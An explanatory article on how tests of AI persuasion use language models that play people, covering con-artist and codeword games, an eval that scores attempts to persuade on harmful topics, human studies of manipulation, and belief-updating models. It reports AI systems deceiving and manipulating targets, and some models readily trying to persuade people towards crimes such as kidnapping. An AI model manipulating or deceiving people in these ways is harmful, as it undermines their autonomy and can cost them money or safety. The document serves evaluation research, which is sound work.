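# Validating simulated people for tests of AI persuasion and social engineering

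## Why and how AI persuasion is tested on simulated people

Tests of AI persuasion measure how much an AI system can change what people believe or do. Most of the systems tested are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and can hold a written conversation. The direct method is to let the model talk to real people, then compare their opinions or actions with those of people who never talked to it. Many testers use a cheaper method, in which the model talks to a simulated person, usually another language model instructed to play a human. Developers then cite the result in their safety reports as evidence about people. How good that evidence is depends on how closely the simulated person resembles a real one and on what the tester wants to conclude, since some conclusions require a much closer resemblance than others.

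Persuasion is the broadest term in this field. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), uses it for any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses the person's capacity to reason, for instance by playing on fear or misrepresenting information, and deception (deliberately causing a false belief) is one form of it. Coercion is different from both because it works by taking options away. Social engineering, a term from computer security, is manipulation by an attacker who wants someone to send money, reveal a password or let a stranger into a system.

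A reasoned argument and a frightening lie can change someone's opinion by the same amount, so a test that records only that change cannot distinguish persuasion from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure both efficacy, which is whether the person's belief or behaviour changed, and propensity, which is how often the model used manipulative tactics, whether or not they worked.

### One test taken apart

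MakeMePay is a simple example of a test on a simulated person. OpenAI wrote the original, and *Make Me Pay*, from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that evaluates advanced AI, is a version that runs on any developer's model. In a conversation between two language models, one plays a con artist who tries to get money from the other, the mark, which starts with $100 and can donate some, all or none of it. The con artist is the persuader, the AI system whose power to influence is being tested. The mark is the target, the person (here a simulated one) whom the persuader tries to influence. By default, the test runs twenty conversations, each of which stops after fifteen turns. The outcome measure is the share of conversations that end in a donation, together with the total amount donated. Testers have to infer for themselves what these results mean for real people.

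A persona prompt instructs a language model to play the mark as a particular kind of person. Testers can choose among three. The balanced mark is careful with money but not especially suspicious. The guarded mark is warned that the other party will try to deceive it and is told not to give money away for any reason. The generous mark is told to give its money away as soon as possible, for philanthropic reasons. Changing only the persona prompt could presumably move the donation rate from near zero to near 100%, even with the same persuader. The test also has no human benchmark, meaning the responses of real people to the same material, so it can't show which of the three marks is closest to an ordinary person with $100.

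### Why testers use stand-ins, and how they build them

Testing AI persuasion on real people is slow and expensive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report experiments from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. At the median lengths of ten to fourteen minutes, that is roughly four thousand hours of participants' time. The researchers also paid human persuaders for comparison, some of them £140 an hour. Simulation can be much faster. The UK AI Security Institute's *MakeMeSay* describes a trial in which one tester ran twenty games of a different OpenAI test in 57 minutes. OpenAI had run 1,600 games, but the tester stopped at twenty, citing time and computing cost.

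Testing persuasion on real people can also harm them. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm in an experiment, so their participants made choices about fictional investment funds and food supplements. This works for money and mild health claims, but terrorist recruitment has no harmless version to try on volunteers, so researchers can only test it on simulated people.

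Four ways of building a stand-in are common, and they differ in how much human data goes in.

- A persona prompt needs none. To get a whole population, the tester writes many prompts, say one for each combination of age, region and party in a census table, and runs them all on the same language model.
- A digital twin is a simulated person built from one real individual's answers, interviews or records. The tester puts the material in front of the model and asks how that individual would respond to something new, which the individual can later answer too.
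- Fine-tuning continues a model's training on records of what many people said or chose, so that the human data alters the model itself and not just its instructions. Centaur, which its makers trained on choices from psychology experiments, is an example.
- An equation can steer the target from outside: a formula stores the target's belief as a number and moves it after every message, and the language model only puts the current belief into words.

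### What developers have reported

MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, the two tests that recur in developers' documents, both use a plain language model as the target. In MakeMeSay, the persuader receives a secret codeword and must get the target to say it in conversation without arousing suspicion. The persuader loses if the target never says the word or can work out what it was, and breaks the rules if it says the word first. According to the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI reported win rates of 30% for GPT-4o and 40% for the later o1. In the twenty-game trial, GPT-4o won 35% of games, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. It also broke the rules in 20% of the games, so a model can score badly because it plays the game incorrectly.

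xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has drawn the firmest conclusions from this test. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives a win rate of 13% for Grok 4 and zero for Grok 4.1, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives 8% for Grok 4.20. The target each time was a version of Grok 3 Mini, a smaller model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. On this basis xAI judged that Grok 4.1 posed no risk from advanced persuasion capabilities and that Grok 4.20 posed no significant one, since it did poorly on what xAI itself called a particularly simple benchmark. By August the test had gone: xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes measures of honesty and of sycophancy (giving up a correct answer to agree with the user) but none of persuasion or manipulation.

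xAI's reasoning would hold if MakeMeSay were an easier version of persuading a person, so that a model which fails at the one must fail at the other. It is hard to see why that should be so. Slipping a word into someone's mouth is a parlour game. Changing an opinion about public policy seems, on the evidence of Hackenburg and colleagues, to depend heavily on supplying a large number of checkable claims quickly. Grok 4.20 was in fact one of the six models in their experiments, and as a group the six moved real people's opinions further than any class of human persuader did. A group average can hide a weak member, so this doesn't show that xAI was wrong about Grok 4.20. It does show how little a win rate of 8% rules out. TakeOverBench's *Persuasion & manipulation*, a page that tracks MakeMeSay scores, carries a similar caution: persuading other models might be qualitatively different from persuading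 humans.

OpenAI's use of MakeMePay has the same gap. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 is better at convincing other AIs to give it money*, a repost of a news report, quotes OpenAI's definition of persuasion risk, which concerns convincing people to change their beliefs or to act. But the headline result was that GPT-4.5 succeeded in getting GPT-4o, another model, to donate virtual money.

### Scoring the attempt

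A test can instead measure whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether the target gives in. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which also uses a persuader and a simulated user with an initial belief. Its 600 topics range from the merits of cake over pie to abducting people for ransom. A third model, outside the conversation, reads the persuader's messages and judges whether they contain an attempt to persuade. Because the score is based on those messages, the simulated user mainly has to keep the conversation going, and its realism matters much less.

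The method has revealed large differences between models. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the plainly harmful topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, up from 35% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's rate also varied with its reasoning setting, from about 90% at a low level to about 25% at a high one.

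Kowal and colleagues argue that for crimes of this kind, an attempt to persuade is worrying by itself, because even a tiny success rate could do serious harm and a failed attempt may still plant a doubt. This seems right for terrorism but is less convincing for ordinary politics or sales, since how often a model tries to persuade people doesn't measure how good it is at persuading them.

The tactics a persuader tries depend partly on how its target responds. When Akbulut and colleagues had a model converse with synthetic participants, it used manipulative tactics more often than it did with real people. They think this is probably because the two kinds of participant behave differently in conversation.

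### Tests on real people

The same DeepMind research shows what testing on real people involves. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 participants (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India). Participants rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read slanted information cards, while the rest talked for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with half of the people it talked to. For the other half, they gave it the goal without those instructions and told it not to deceive. Participants then rated their belief again and made choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as signing a petition, giving part of a bonus to a civic group, staking money on an investment plan, or trading the bonus for a trial of a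 supplement. The researchers explained afterwards what had been fictional.

The model's effects on beliefs often differed from its effects on actions. On public policy, it was better than the cards at changing beliefs and collecting signatures, but not at collecting donations. In finance, people who had talked to it were more willing to stake money. In health, it changed some beliefs but no actions, and without the manipulative instructions it was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs people already leaned towards. Results from India differed from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On public policy, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies with the manipulative instructions and in 8.8% without them. The two versions did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded, so counting manipulative attempts would have been a misleading way to measure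 their effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade people better than skilled humans could. In their first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. An intervention's treatment effect is the difference it makes to the average outcome compared with such a group, measured here in points on the 100-point scale.

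| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points when coached with a tool that showed what it would have said in their place. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. In a fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity raised it by less than 7 pence.

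The researchers followed up with the participants in September 2026. Among those who responded, AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable. Researchers can't do this kind of follow-up with a simulated person that exists only for the length of a conversation.

Human tests also have limits. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long conversation with a stranger, and King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, cautions that behaviour in DeepMind's laboratory setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. King also reports that Google has added harmful manipulation to the capability levels it tracks in its safety framework, and that it used these human evaluations to test Gemini 3 Pro.

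### Five conclusions and what each one needs

Let *h* be the effect that a persuader has on real people and *s* its effect on simulated ones. The simulation's error is then *b* = *s* − *h*. Testers may want to draw any of five conclusions, which have very different requirements for *b*.

If the conclusion is only that *the model attempts persuasion*, it does not depend on *h* or *s*. The simulated person has to respond plausibly enough not to distort what the persuader does next, and the judge has to recognise attempts at persuasion.

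*One persuader beats another* is a claim about order. For persuaders A and B, the true gap is

*h*<sub>A</sub> − *h*<sub>B</sub> = (*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>) − (*b*<sub>A</sub> − *b*<sub>B</sub>).

When simulated people are used to compare two persuaders, A and B, an error that is the same for both cancels out. The simulated people could be twenty points too easy to persuade and still rank A and B correctly. The ranking can be wrong, however, if they have a weakness that happens to suit one persuader's style. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the unconstrained AI wrote about 294 words per reply and the constrained one about 55, and the difference in speed and length added 4.2 points to the unconstrained AI's effect on human readers. A language model doesn't tire as it reads, so the longer replies may not have the same advantage with simulated readers, or any at all.

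To say that *the effect has a certain size*, the tester needs *b* to be small, because nothing cancels it out. A belief change is a target's stated belief after persuasion minus the same target's stated belief before it. The tester can treat a ten-point change in a simulated person as equal to a ten-point change in a human only if someone has checked that the scales match. The DeepMind results also show that a ten-point change in attitude doesn't translate into a known number of petition signatures or pounds.

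The claim that *certain people are more susceptible* concerns differences between people, which are usually smaller than the average effect. To test it, a simulation's error must be the same for every group. The Indian results suggest that this condition could easily fail for a simulation that testers had checked only in Britain or America. The differences can also be small. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. A simulation that is right on average could miss a difference of 1.6 points, or produce a false one based on a stereotype.

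The hardest conclusion to support is that *the risk lies below a threshold*, because it is a claim about an upper limit. The simulated effect, plus the largest amount by which the simulation might plausibly understate the real one, has to stay below the threshold for the most persuasive version of the model that a misuser could obtain and for the people most susceptible to it. Even studies with human participants can fail to show this. Google reported no evidence that Gemini 3 Pro's greater use of manipulation made it more effective at manipulating people. Kowal and colleagues object that, on one measure, the odds of a change of belief had more than doubled on average since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the error bars were too wide for the study to establish an increase of that size. Failing to find an effect is weak evidence of its absence when the test had little chance of finding it. Using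 simulated people adds an error of unknown size to this statistical uncertainty.

### False reassurance and false alarm

A test can mistakenly pass a dangerous model or flag a harmless one. Passing a dangerous model is the worse error, partly because it is less likely to be caught. After a model is flagged, somebody usually checks the result, perhaps with a human study, and finds the mistake after some delay and the expense of the study. Nobody has much reason to check a reassuring result, so the dangerous model is released to millions of users, and the error is discovered only after it has harmed some of them, if at all.

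Caution is justified when treating the model as dangerous has a lower expected loss than treating it as safe. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, given the test result, *R* the loss from false reassurance and *A* the loss from a false alarm. Treating the model as safe has an expected loss of *pR*, and treating it as dangerous has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*A*, so caution is better whenever *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *R*). If false reassurance is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, that threshold is 10%, and a reassuring score is only useful if it brings *p* below it. A low MakeMeSay score against Grok 3 Mini is unlikely to do that without some evidence that the scores track success with real people.

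False alarms are harmful too, because they can lead a developer to block useful persuasion, such as helping someone quit smoking. A team that has investigated several false alarms will also start to ignore the test.

The direction of the simulation's error therefore matters as much as its size. If testers know that their simulated people give in more easily than real ones, for this kind of persuader and topic, then a persuader that fails with them will probably fail with real people too, while a high score calls for a human study. If the simulated people are known to be too stubborn, success against them is a serious warning, but failure is very weak evidence that the persuader would fail with real people. Testers who have never compared their simulated people with real ones do not know which case they are in.

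## Models that predict responses and models that explain them

If simulated people respond to a persuader as real people do, the simulation works for that persuader. Whether it will also work for a stronger persuader, or one with different tactics, depends partly on whether the model behind it is predictive or explanatory. Testers judge a predictive model only by how closely its outputs match human responses. An explanatory model specifies the process that produces a response, so researchers can test its parts and change them separately. The difference matters for persuasion because the systems that worry developers most are usually new and untested on people.

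### Two aims that can conflict

The statistician Galit Shmueli separated these aims in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010). When a model predicts a new case, its expected squared error has three parts:

expected error = noise + bias<sup>2</sup> + variance.

Noise is variation that no model could predict. Bias is the gap between the model's average prediction and the true average, and it tends to be larger when the model misdescribes the process. Variance is how much the predictions would change if researchers fitted the model to a different sample. Researchers who want an explanation try to eliminate bias, while those who want predictions try to minimise total error and will accept some bias if it reduces variance by more. A false model can therefore predict better than the true one, especially when data are scarce and noisy. For example, a bank might predict who will fall for a scam more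 accurately from age and past payments than from a correct theory of trust whose quantities it can barely measure.

Psychology has mostly favoured explanation over prediction. Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall argued in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (2017) that this had left the field with many detailed theories of mental processes but little ability to predict what people would do. In *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (2021), Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and colleagues distinguished prediction under the conditions in which the data were collected from the harder task of prediction after those conditions change. They call work on the harder task integrative modelling. Persuasion tests usually require this kind of prediction because a new persuader changes the conditions.

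### Centaur

Centaur applies the predictive approach on a large scale. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it from Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They fine-tuned Llama on Psych-101, which contains more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They rewrote each experiment in plain language by hand and put each participant's whole session, including every choice, in one document. Fine-tuning left Llama's own parameters unchanged and adjusted a small number of added ones so that the model gave higher probabilities to the choices people had made.

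The usual score for such a model is the average negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *x*<sub>t</sub>).

Here *a*<sub>t</sub> is the choice the person made at decision *t*, *x*<sub>t</sub> is all the model's input up to that point, *p* is the probability the model gave to that choice, and *T* is the number of decisions. A lower score is better. With two options, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 scores log 2, or about 0.693.

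Binz and colleagues first tested Centaur on new people in familiar experiments. They had kept a tenth of the data out of training, and Centaur predicted those participants' choices better than existing cognitive models did. They then changed the experiments. In the two-step task, a participant picks one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet otherwise. The participant then picks one of two aliens on that planet, whose chances of having treasure drift slowly through the session. Centaur had trained on the version with rockets, and the new version replaced them with flying carpets. On the new version, Centaur scored 0.51, a cognitive model designed for the task 0.61, and the original Llama 0.63, where lower is better, according to figures collected in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026). These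 scores mean that the models typically gave the choice the person actually made a probability of 60%, 54% and 53%, respectively. Centaur was clearly the best of the three, but individual choices remained hard to predict.

Centaur can also play by itself, which is closer to what a simulated person has to do in a persuasion test. In the two-step task, some people repeat whatever choice was just rewarded, some work out which rocket is more likely to reach the better planet, and many do a bit of both. Centaur's simulated sessions showed a similar mixture. Another check used a study in which participants guessed the moves of either human or artificial players in four economic games. Centaur predicted the human players' moves with 64% accuracy and the artificial players' moves with 35%. The original participants had also found the human players easier to predict.

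The claims made for Centaur have become more modest. According to *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025), the preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), presented it as the first true unified model of human cognition, while the published paper uses the phrase only in its conclusion and makes no strong claim of it. The published paper, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, still claims broadly that Centaur can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language. Taken literally, that would include a conversation with a con artist. But the training experiments mostly concern gambles, memory, learning from examples and games of repeated choice, and nobody tries to change the participant's mind in those kinds of task.

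### The case against Centaur as an explanation

Orr and colleagues, nine cognitive scientists, object that Centaur contains no account of how people think, and call it a model of behaviour "sans cognition". A theory of memory rules out some patterns, such as people recalling an event more easily the longer ago it happened, or remembering long lists better than short ones. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur could have learned either pattern if the training data had contained it. The result with artificial players is only a partial answer to this objection. It shows that Centaur, after training on people, predicts people better than it predicts artificial players, but the same method, applied to artificial players, might have produced an equally good model of them.

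They also argue that if Centaur's predictions failed, no theory of the mind would have to change, because the fault could lie in the training data, the fine-tuning method, the design of the network or any of its 70 billion parameters. Their title therefore borrows the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's phrase "not even wrong". They further criticise how Centaur was compared with people and with rival models. Human participants in a reaction-time experiment see colours on a screen and press a key, whereas Centaur reads a written record of such presses, and nobody has tested whether people respond the same way to the written version. The rival cognitive models also left out those built on cognitive architectures, which are computer models of the whole mind with explicit parts for memory, attention and learning.

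A tester who only wants simulated people to respond realistically could accept most of this and still use them, just as a flight simulator is useful even though it can't fly. Orr and colleagues' advice about where to use Centaur is harder to dismiss. They recommend it for purposes where little depends on safety or reliability, or where conditions are stable and extrapolation doesn't matter much. A test meant to show that a new persuader is safe fits neither description, because safety depends on the result and the model has to extrapolate to a persuader that is new.

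Da Pelo and colleagues tried to measure the gap between matching people's behaviour and sharing the mechanism behind it. From research on the two-step task they derived four requirements for a model that works as people do. It should learn from each reward as it arrives, evaluate a rocket by the planets it may reach and what they are worth, remember the first choice until the outcome is known, and have a limited memory. They judged that Centaur meets only the third. Its parameters don't change during a session, it has no explicit step for evaluating rockets, and it can refer back to everything in a session of up to about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while people can hold about three or four items in mind at once. Centaur scored 0.17 out of 1 for structure and 0.96 for matching human behaviour. The exact numbers depend on the weight given to each requirement and on the theory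 of human learning used, although the structure score stayed between 0.13 and 0.22 when they varied the weights by 30%.

The memory requirement seems the most important for persuasion. Twenty minutes into a conversation, a person has forgotten many of the persuader's early claims, so they may miss a contradiction or fail to follow a long argument. A language model still has the whole transcript, so it could catch lies that people miss, or be persuaded by the combined effect of many claims that people would have forgotten. A tester can't tell in advance which error will be larger.

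Critics dispute whether some of Centaur's other successes are evidence that it shares a mechanism with people. After fine-tuning, its internal activity predicted people's brain scans better than Llama's did. The uncertainty in its predictions also accounted for 87% of the variation in people's response times, against 75% for Llama. Da Pelo and colleagues argue that the response-time result follows from the training. People take longer over choices they are undecided about, so a model that has learned the probabilities of their choices will also track their response times, even if it contains nothing like deliberation. Orr and colleagues make a similar point about the brain scans. That analysis used a separate regression for each person and brain region, so the match may show only that brains and Centaur both carry information about the task.

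### Tests for shortcuts

A model can score well by using a shortcut, a regularity in the test that has little to do with the behaviour being tested. Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that a model could reach Centaur's score on the two-step task without special training on human choices. They gave each of five ordinary language models a file about how the task paid out. The best, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.54 and the worst, DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.58, against Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better).

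This experiment doesn't show that ordinary language models predict people as well as Centaur does. When the researchers removed information about the current trial's reward from the file, two of the models' scores worsened to 0.669 and 0.688, barely better than guessing. Real participants choose before they see the reward, so the models had an unfair advantage if their input included it. Da Pelo and colleagues also warn against treating their scores and Centaur's as strictly comparable. They had to estimate the models' probabilities by asking the same question 150 times, whereas Binz and colleagues read Centaur's probabilities directly. The experiment does illustrate how easily a good fit can come from something other than a model of people.

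Another possible shortcut is to copy the participant's earlier answers. Someone who has rated the last ten items 4 out of 5 will probably rate the next one 4 too, and a model can predict that rating without understanding the items. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in programming, a field far from Centaur's training. Centaur and Llama predicted responses from nine published studies in which programmers had read code and then predicted its output, rated its readability or looked for errors. Centaur's predictions were closer to the human responses than Llama's. Removing parts of the input showed that Centaur depended less than Llama on earlier trials and answers, and benefited more from information about the task.

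That is fairly good evidence of transfer, meaning accuracy on people, topics or persuaders unlike those used to fit or check a model. The comparison with Llama also helps address training leakage, the possibility that a language model has already read the studies or their results. Centaur and Llama share their original training, so leakage alone would not obviously favour Centaur.

Centaur's makers accept that it needs more testing of this kind. Whalen, in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior*, quotes Binz saying that the model "needs to be externally validated by the research community". Whalen adds that the training data came mainly from educated people in industrialised Western countries, and that the team plans to quadruple the data and include a broader population.

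Researchers can use Centaur to find explanations, which is its developers' more interesting reply to the charge that it explains nothing. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* includes a case study about choices between options with several ratings. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe the participants' strategy in words, and turned the description into a formal model. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the formal model got wrong, including cases where participants had picked the option with fewer positive ratings overall. After they revised the formal model to cover such cases, it predicted as well as Centaur and people could still understand it.

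This largely concedes the critics' point, since the explanation is in the formal model and not in Centaur. But Centaur is still useful for estimating roughly how much of the behaviour is predictable, and the cases that only it gets right show where the formal model could be improved. A tester could study persuasion the same way, using a predictive model trained on real conversations to find where a simple theory of belief change fails.

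### Four equations for a change of mind

An explanatory model of persuasion needs a rule that turns an old belief and some new evidence into a new belief. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) draw four such rules from economics and cognitive science in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. The formulas below are for a claim that is either true or false. Let *p* be the target's prior, the probability the target gives the claim before seeing the evidence. Let *L* be the likelihood ratio, how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

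Bayes' rule is the standard of rational belief:

*B* = *pL* / (*pL* + 1 − *p*).

Affine distortion mixes the Bayesian answer with a reference belief *r*:

*A* = χ*r* + (1 − χ)*B*, with χ between 0 and 1.

If *r* is the prior, the target moves in the right direction but only part of the way. This describes someone who is generally slow to change their mind.

Motivated updating has the same form, but the weight on the prior depends on the evidence:

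*M* = *kp* + (1 − *k*)*B*, where *k* is the weight that maximises *U*(*M*, *B*, *p*).

The function *U* describes a trade-off between following the evidence and keeping a belief one is attached to. To get numbers, Cheng and colleagues use an approximation, which is *k* = *c*((*B* − *p*)/*B*)<sup>*d*</sup>, capped at 1, when the evidence supports the claim. Here *c* and *d* are positive constants. The target resists more when the evidence would move the target further.

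Grether's rule, named after the economist David Grether, puts separate exponents on the prior and the evidence:

*G* = *p*<sup>α</sup>*L*<sup>β</sup> / (*p*<sup>α</sup>*L*<sup>β</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>α</sup>).

When both exponents are 1, this is Bayes' rule. The target gives the prior too little weight if α is below 1 and too much if α is above 1. Similarly, the target under-reacts to evidence if β is below 1 and over-reacts if β is above 1.

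Suppose a target gives a claim a probability of 0.3 and then sees evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The table shows the resulting belief under each rule, the belief if the evidence were instead a hundred times as likely, and the highest belief that any single piece of evidence could produce. Affine distortion here puts half the weight on the prior, Grether's rule has α = 1 and β = 0.5, and both constants in motivated updating are 1.

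| Rule | Evidence 4 times likelier | Evidence 100 times likelier | Highest possible belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.63 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Grether | 0.46 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Affine distortion | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Motivated updating | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A tester who checked the simulation only with the weaker evidence could not realistically distinguish the last three rules. If beliefs after the message have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the tester would need about 17,000 participants for the conventional 80% chance of detecting the difference between Grether's rule and affine distortion. With the stronger evidence, about a dozen would be enough.

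The choice of rule could also reverse a judgement about safety. If the target sends money once their belief passes 0.7, evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 30 is enough under Grether's rule, but no single piece of evidence is enough under the other two, however strong it is. Three simulations that matched each other and the human benchmark would therefore give conflicting predictions about whether a stronger persuader could succeed.

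The ceiling itself depends on which earlier belief the half-weight rule mixes in, a detail that a tester might not think to check. Suppose the persuader sends three separate messages, each with evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the rule always mixes in the target's original belief of 0.3, the target ends at 0.63. If it mixes in whatever the target believed just before each message, the target ends at 0.74, and more messages would raise the belief further. Both versions give the same result after one message, so a one-message experiment can't distinguish them, but a long conversation with a persuader would.

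Cheng and colleagues describe other rules that seem relevant to persuasion. In correlation neglect, the target treats related pieces of evidence as independent. If the three messages above all repeat one rumour, a Bayesian who realises this stays at 0.63, while a target with correlation neglect goes to 0.96. Under another rule, the target gives extra weight to evidence that fits together as a causal story.

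None of the four equations has a term for fear, flattery or liking the other person, so they fit rational persuasion better than manipulation. Someone also has to assign a number to *L*, which is easy for coloured balls drawn from an urn but hard for a sentence about immigration.

### Making language models follow the equations

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a language model can follow these rules, using criminal trials from the published proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, which run from 1674 to 1913. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divided each transcript into separate pieces of evidence and rated how strongly each supported guilt or innocence. A simulated prosecution then presented the evidence over three rounds to a simulated court, which stated its belief and chose to convict or acquit. The prompt specified which updating rule the court should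 use. The evidence most favourable to conviction came first in one condition and last in the other.

By the end of the third round, the court had seen the same evidence in both conditions, so a Bayesian court should have reached the same verdict in each. None of the language models fully achieved this, even when prompted to follow Bayes' rule. They convicted more often when the strong evidence came first. An equation in a prompt therefore only partly describes the simulated person, because the language model's own biases also affect the result. Steering the target with a formula outside the model would avoid this problem, but the formula would still need a rating for each piece of evidence.

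Large models did broadly follow each rule. When the strong evidence came first, GPT-5 convicted in 87.0% of cases after the first round under Bayes' rule and in 26.1% under affine distortion. A drop makes sense, since affine distortion makes the court more cautious, but its size is odd. Moving a belief halfway back towards the court's prior of 0.5 never carries it across 0.5, so a court that convicted whenever guilt was more likely than innocence would have given the same verdicts under both rules. GPT-5 presumably applied a higher threshold for conviction, as a real court would. This shows that a rule for beliefs isn't enough to predict actions. The simulated person also needs a rule for how sure to be before acting, and in these trials the language model supplied its own.

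Small models followed the rules poorly, so Cheng and colleagues trained three of them by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 minus the distance between the model's stated belief and the belief the equation gave. They then tested the models with more extreme parameter values than those used in training. The average error fell by 26.5%, and the reductions ranged from about 17% for Mistral-7B to about 36% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

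The remaining errors were between 0.17 and 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 17 to 23 points on a 100-point scale. That is larger than the average effect of about 13 points that AI persuaders had on real people in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues. Some of the error would cancel out in an average over many simulated people, and the test parameters were deliberately extreme. But a simulation that deviates this much from its own equation can't measure an effect of ordinary size unless someone has checked that the errors do cancel.

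Training on one rule also transferred badly to a rule of a different kind. After training only on Grether's rule, all three models came closer to Bayes' rule, which is a special case of Grether's. But all three got worse at motivated updating. Llama-3.1-8B's error, for example, rose from 0.190 to 0.260. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training has to cover several kinds of decision-maker.

Simulated people obeying an equation doesn't show that real people obey it, and the study contains little evidence on whether they do. Its human participants were 35 crowd workers who checked the language model's ratings of the evidence. They changed 229 of the 435 ratings to some degree, and their final ratings correlated with the model's at 0.65 for the prosecution's side and 0.62 for the defence's. These correlations may overstate the agreement, because the workers started from the model's ratings.

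The closest thing to a test against human decisions used the historical verdicts. Cheng and colleagues fitted Grether's two exponents and a threshold for conviction to each of 446 court sessions. On ten of those sessions, they compared an equation prompt, which contained the fitted numbers, with a persona prompt, which described the same tendencies in words. With Claude Sonnet 4, the equation prompt matched 80.2% of real verdicts and the persona prompt matched 71.1%. Four other models also did better with equations, by about five or six percentage points, but two Llama models did slightly worse.

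Numbers seem to control a capable language model more precisely than descriptions do, which is useful, but it is less clear that the numbers describe how anyone thinks. The researchers fitted the exponents to verdicts from the same sessions they then used to compare the prompts, which favours the equation. They also treated each session's verdicts as one judge's, although the proceedings record trials by jury, so a session's exponents may average over many people who reasoned differently.

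### Beyond the checked range

The usual argument is that predicting responses is enough within the range testers have checked, but explaining them is necessary outside it. Suppose a simulation has matched people's responses to a hundred persuaders. If the next persuader is similar, the tester can expect another match without knowing why the simulation works. If the next persuader is much stronger, past matches alone don't justify that expectation. The tester also needs a reason to think that whatever produced the earlier responses will still operate, which an explanation is supposed to provide.

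The economist Robert Lucas made the classic version of this argument in 1976. Economists were forecasting the effects of new policies from statistical relationships in past data. Lucas objected that those relationships depended on what people expected the government to do, and that a new policy would change those expectations. Targets of persuasion can adapt too. People who have learned that chatbots may have covert goals might discount what a chatbot tells them, and a simulation fitted to unsuspecting participants would then overstate the chatbot's influence on them.

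Some experimental evidence supports the argument. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues compared economic theories with flexible machine-learning models at predicting how much guaranteed money people would accept in place of a gamble. The flexible models did better when the training and test data came from the same domain, such as the same pool of participants, but the economic theories did better when the domains differed.

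Centaur, by contrast, predicted better than the cognitive model when carpets replaced rockets in the task's story, even though the cognitive model used parameters from the rocket version. The two findings are compatible if broad training can partly substitute for a theory. The flexible models in the gambling study were trained on a narrow set of data, while Centaur started from a general language model and was trained on 160 experiments. A predictive model can therefore still work after some changes, but those tested with Centaur were mild compared with a move to persuasion or social engineering. The carpet version changed the story but kept the task's structure, and the programming studies changed the subject but still had people answer questions alone. In neither case did anyone pressure the participants or adjust tactics to their replies.

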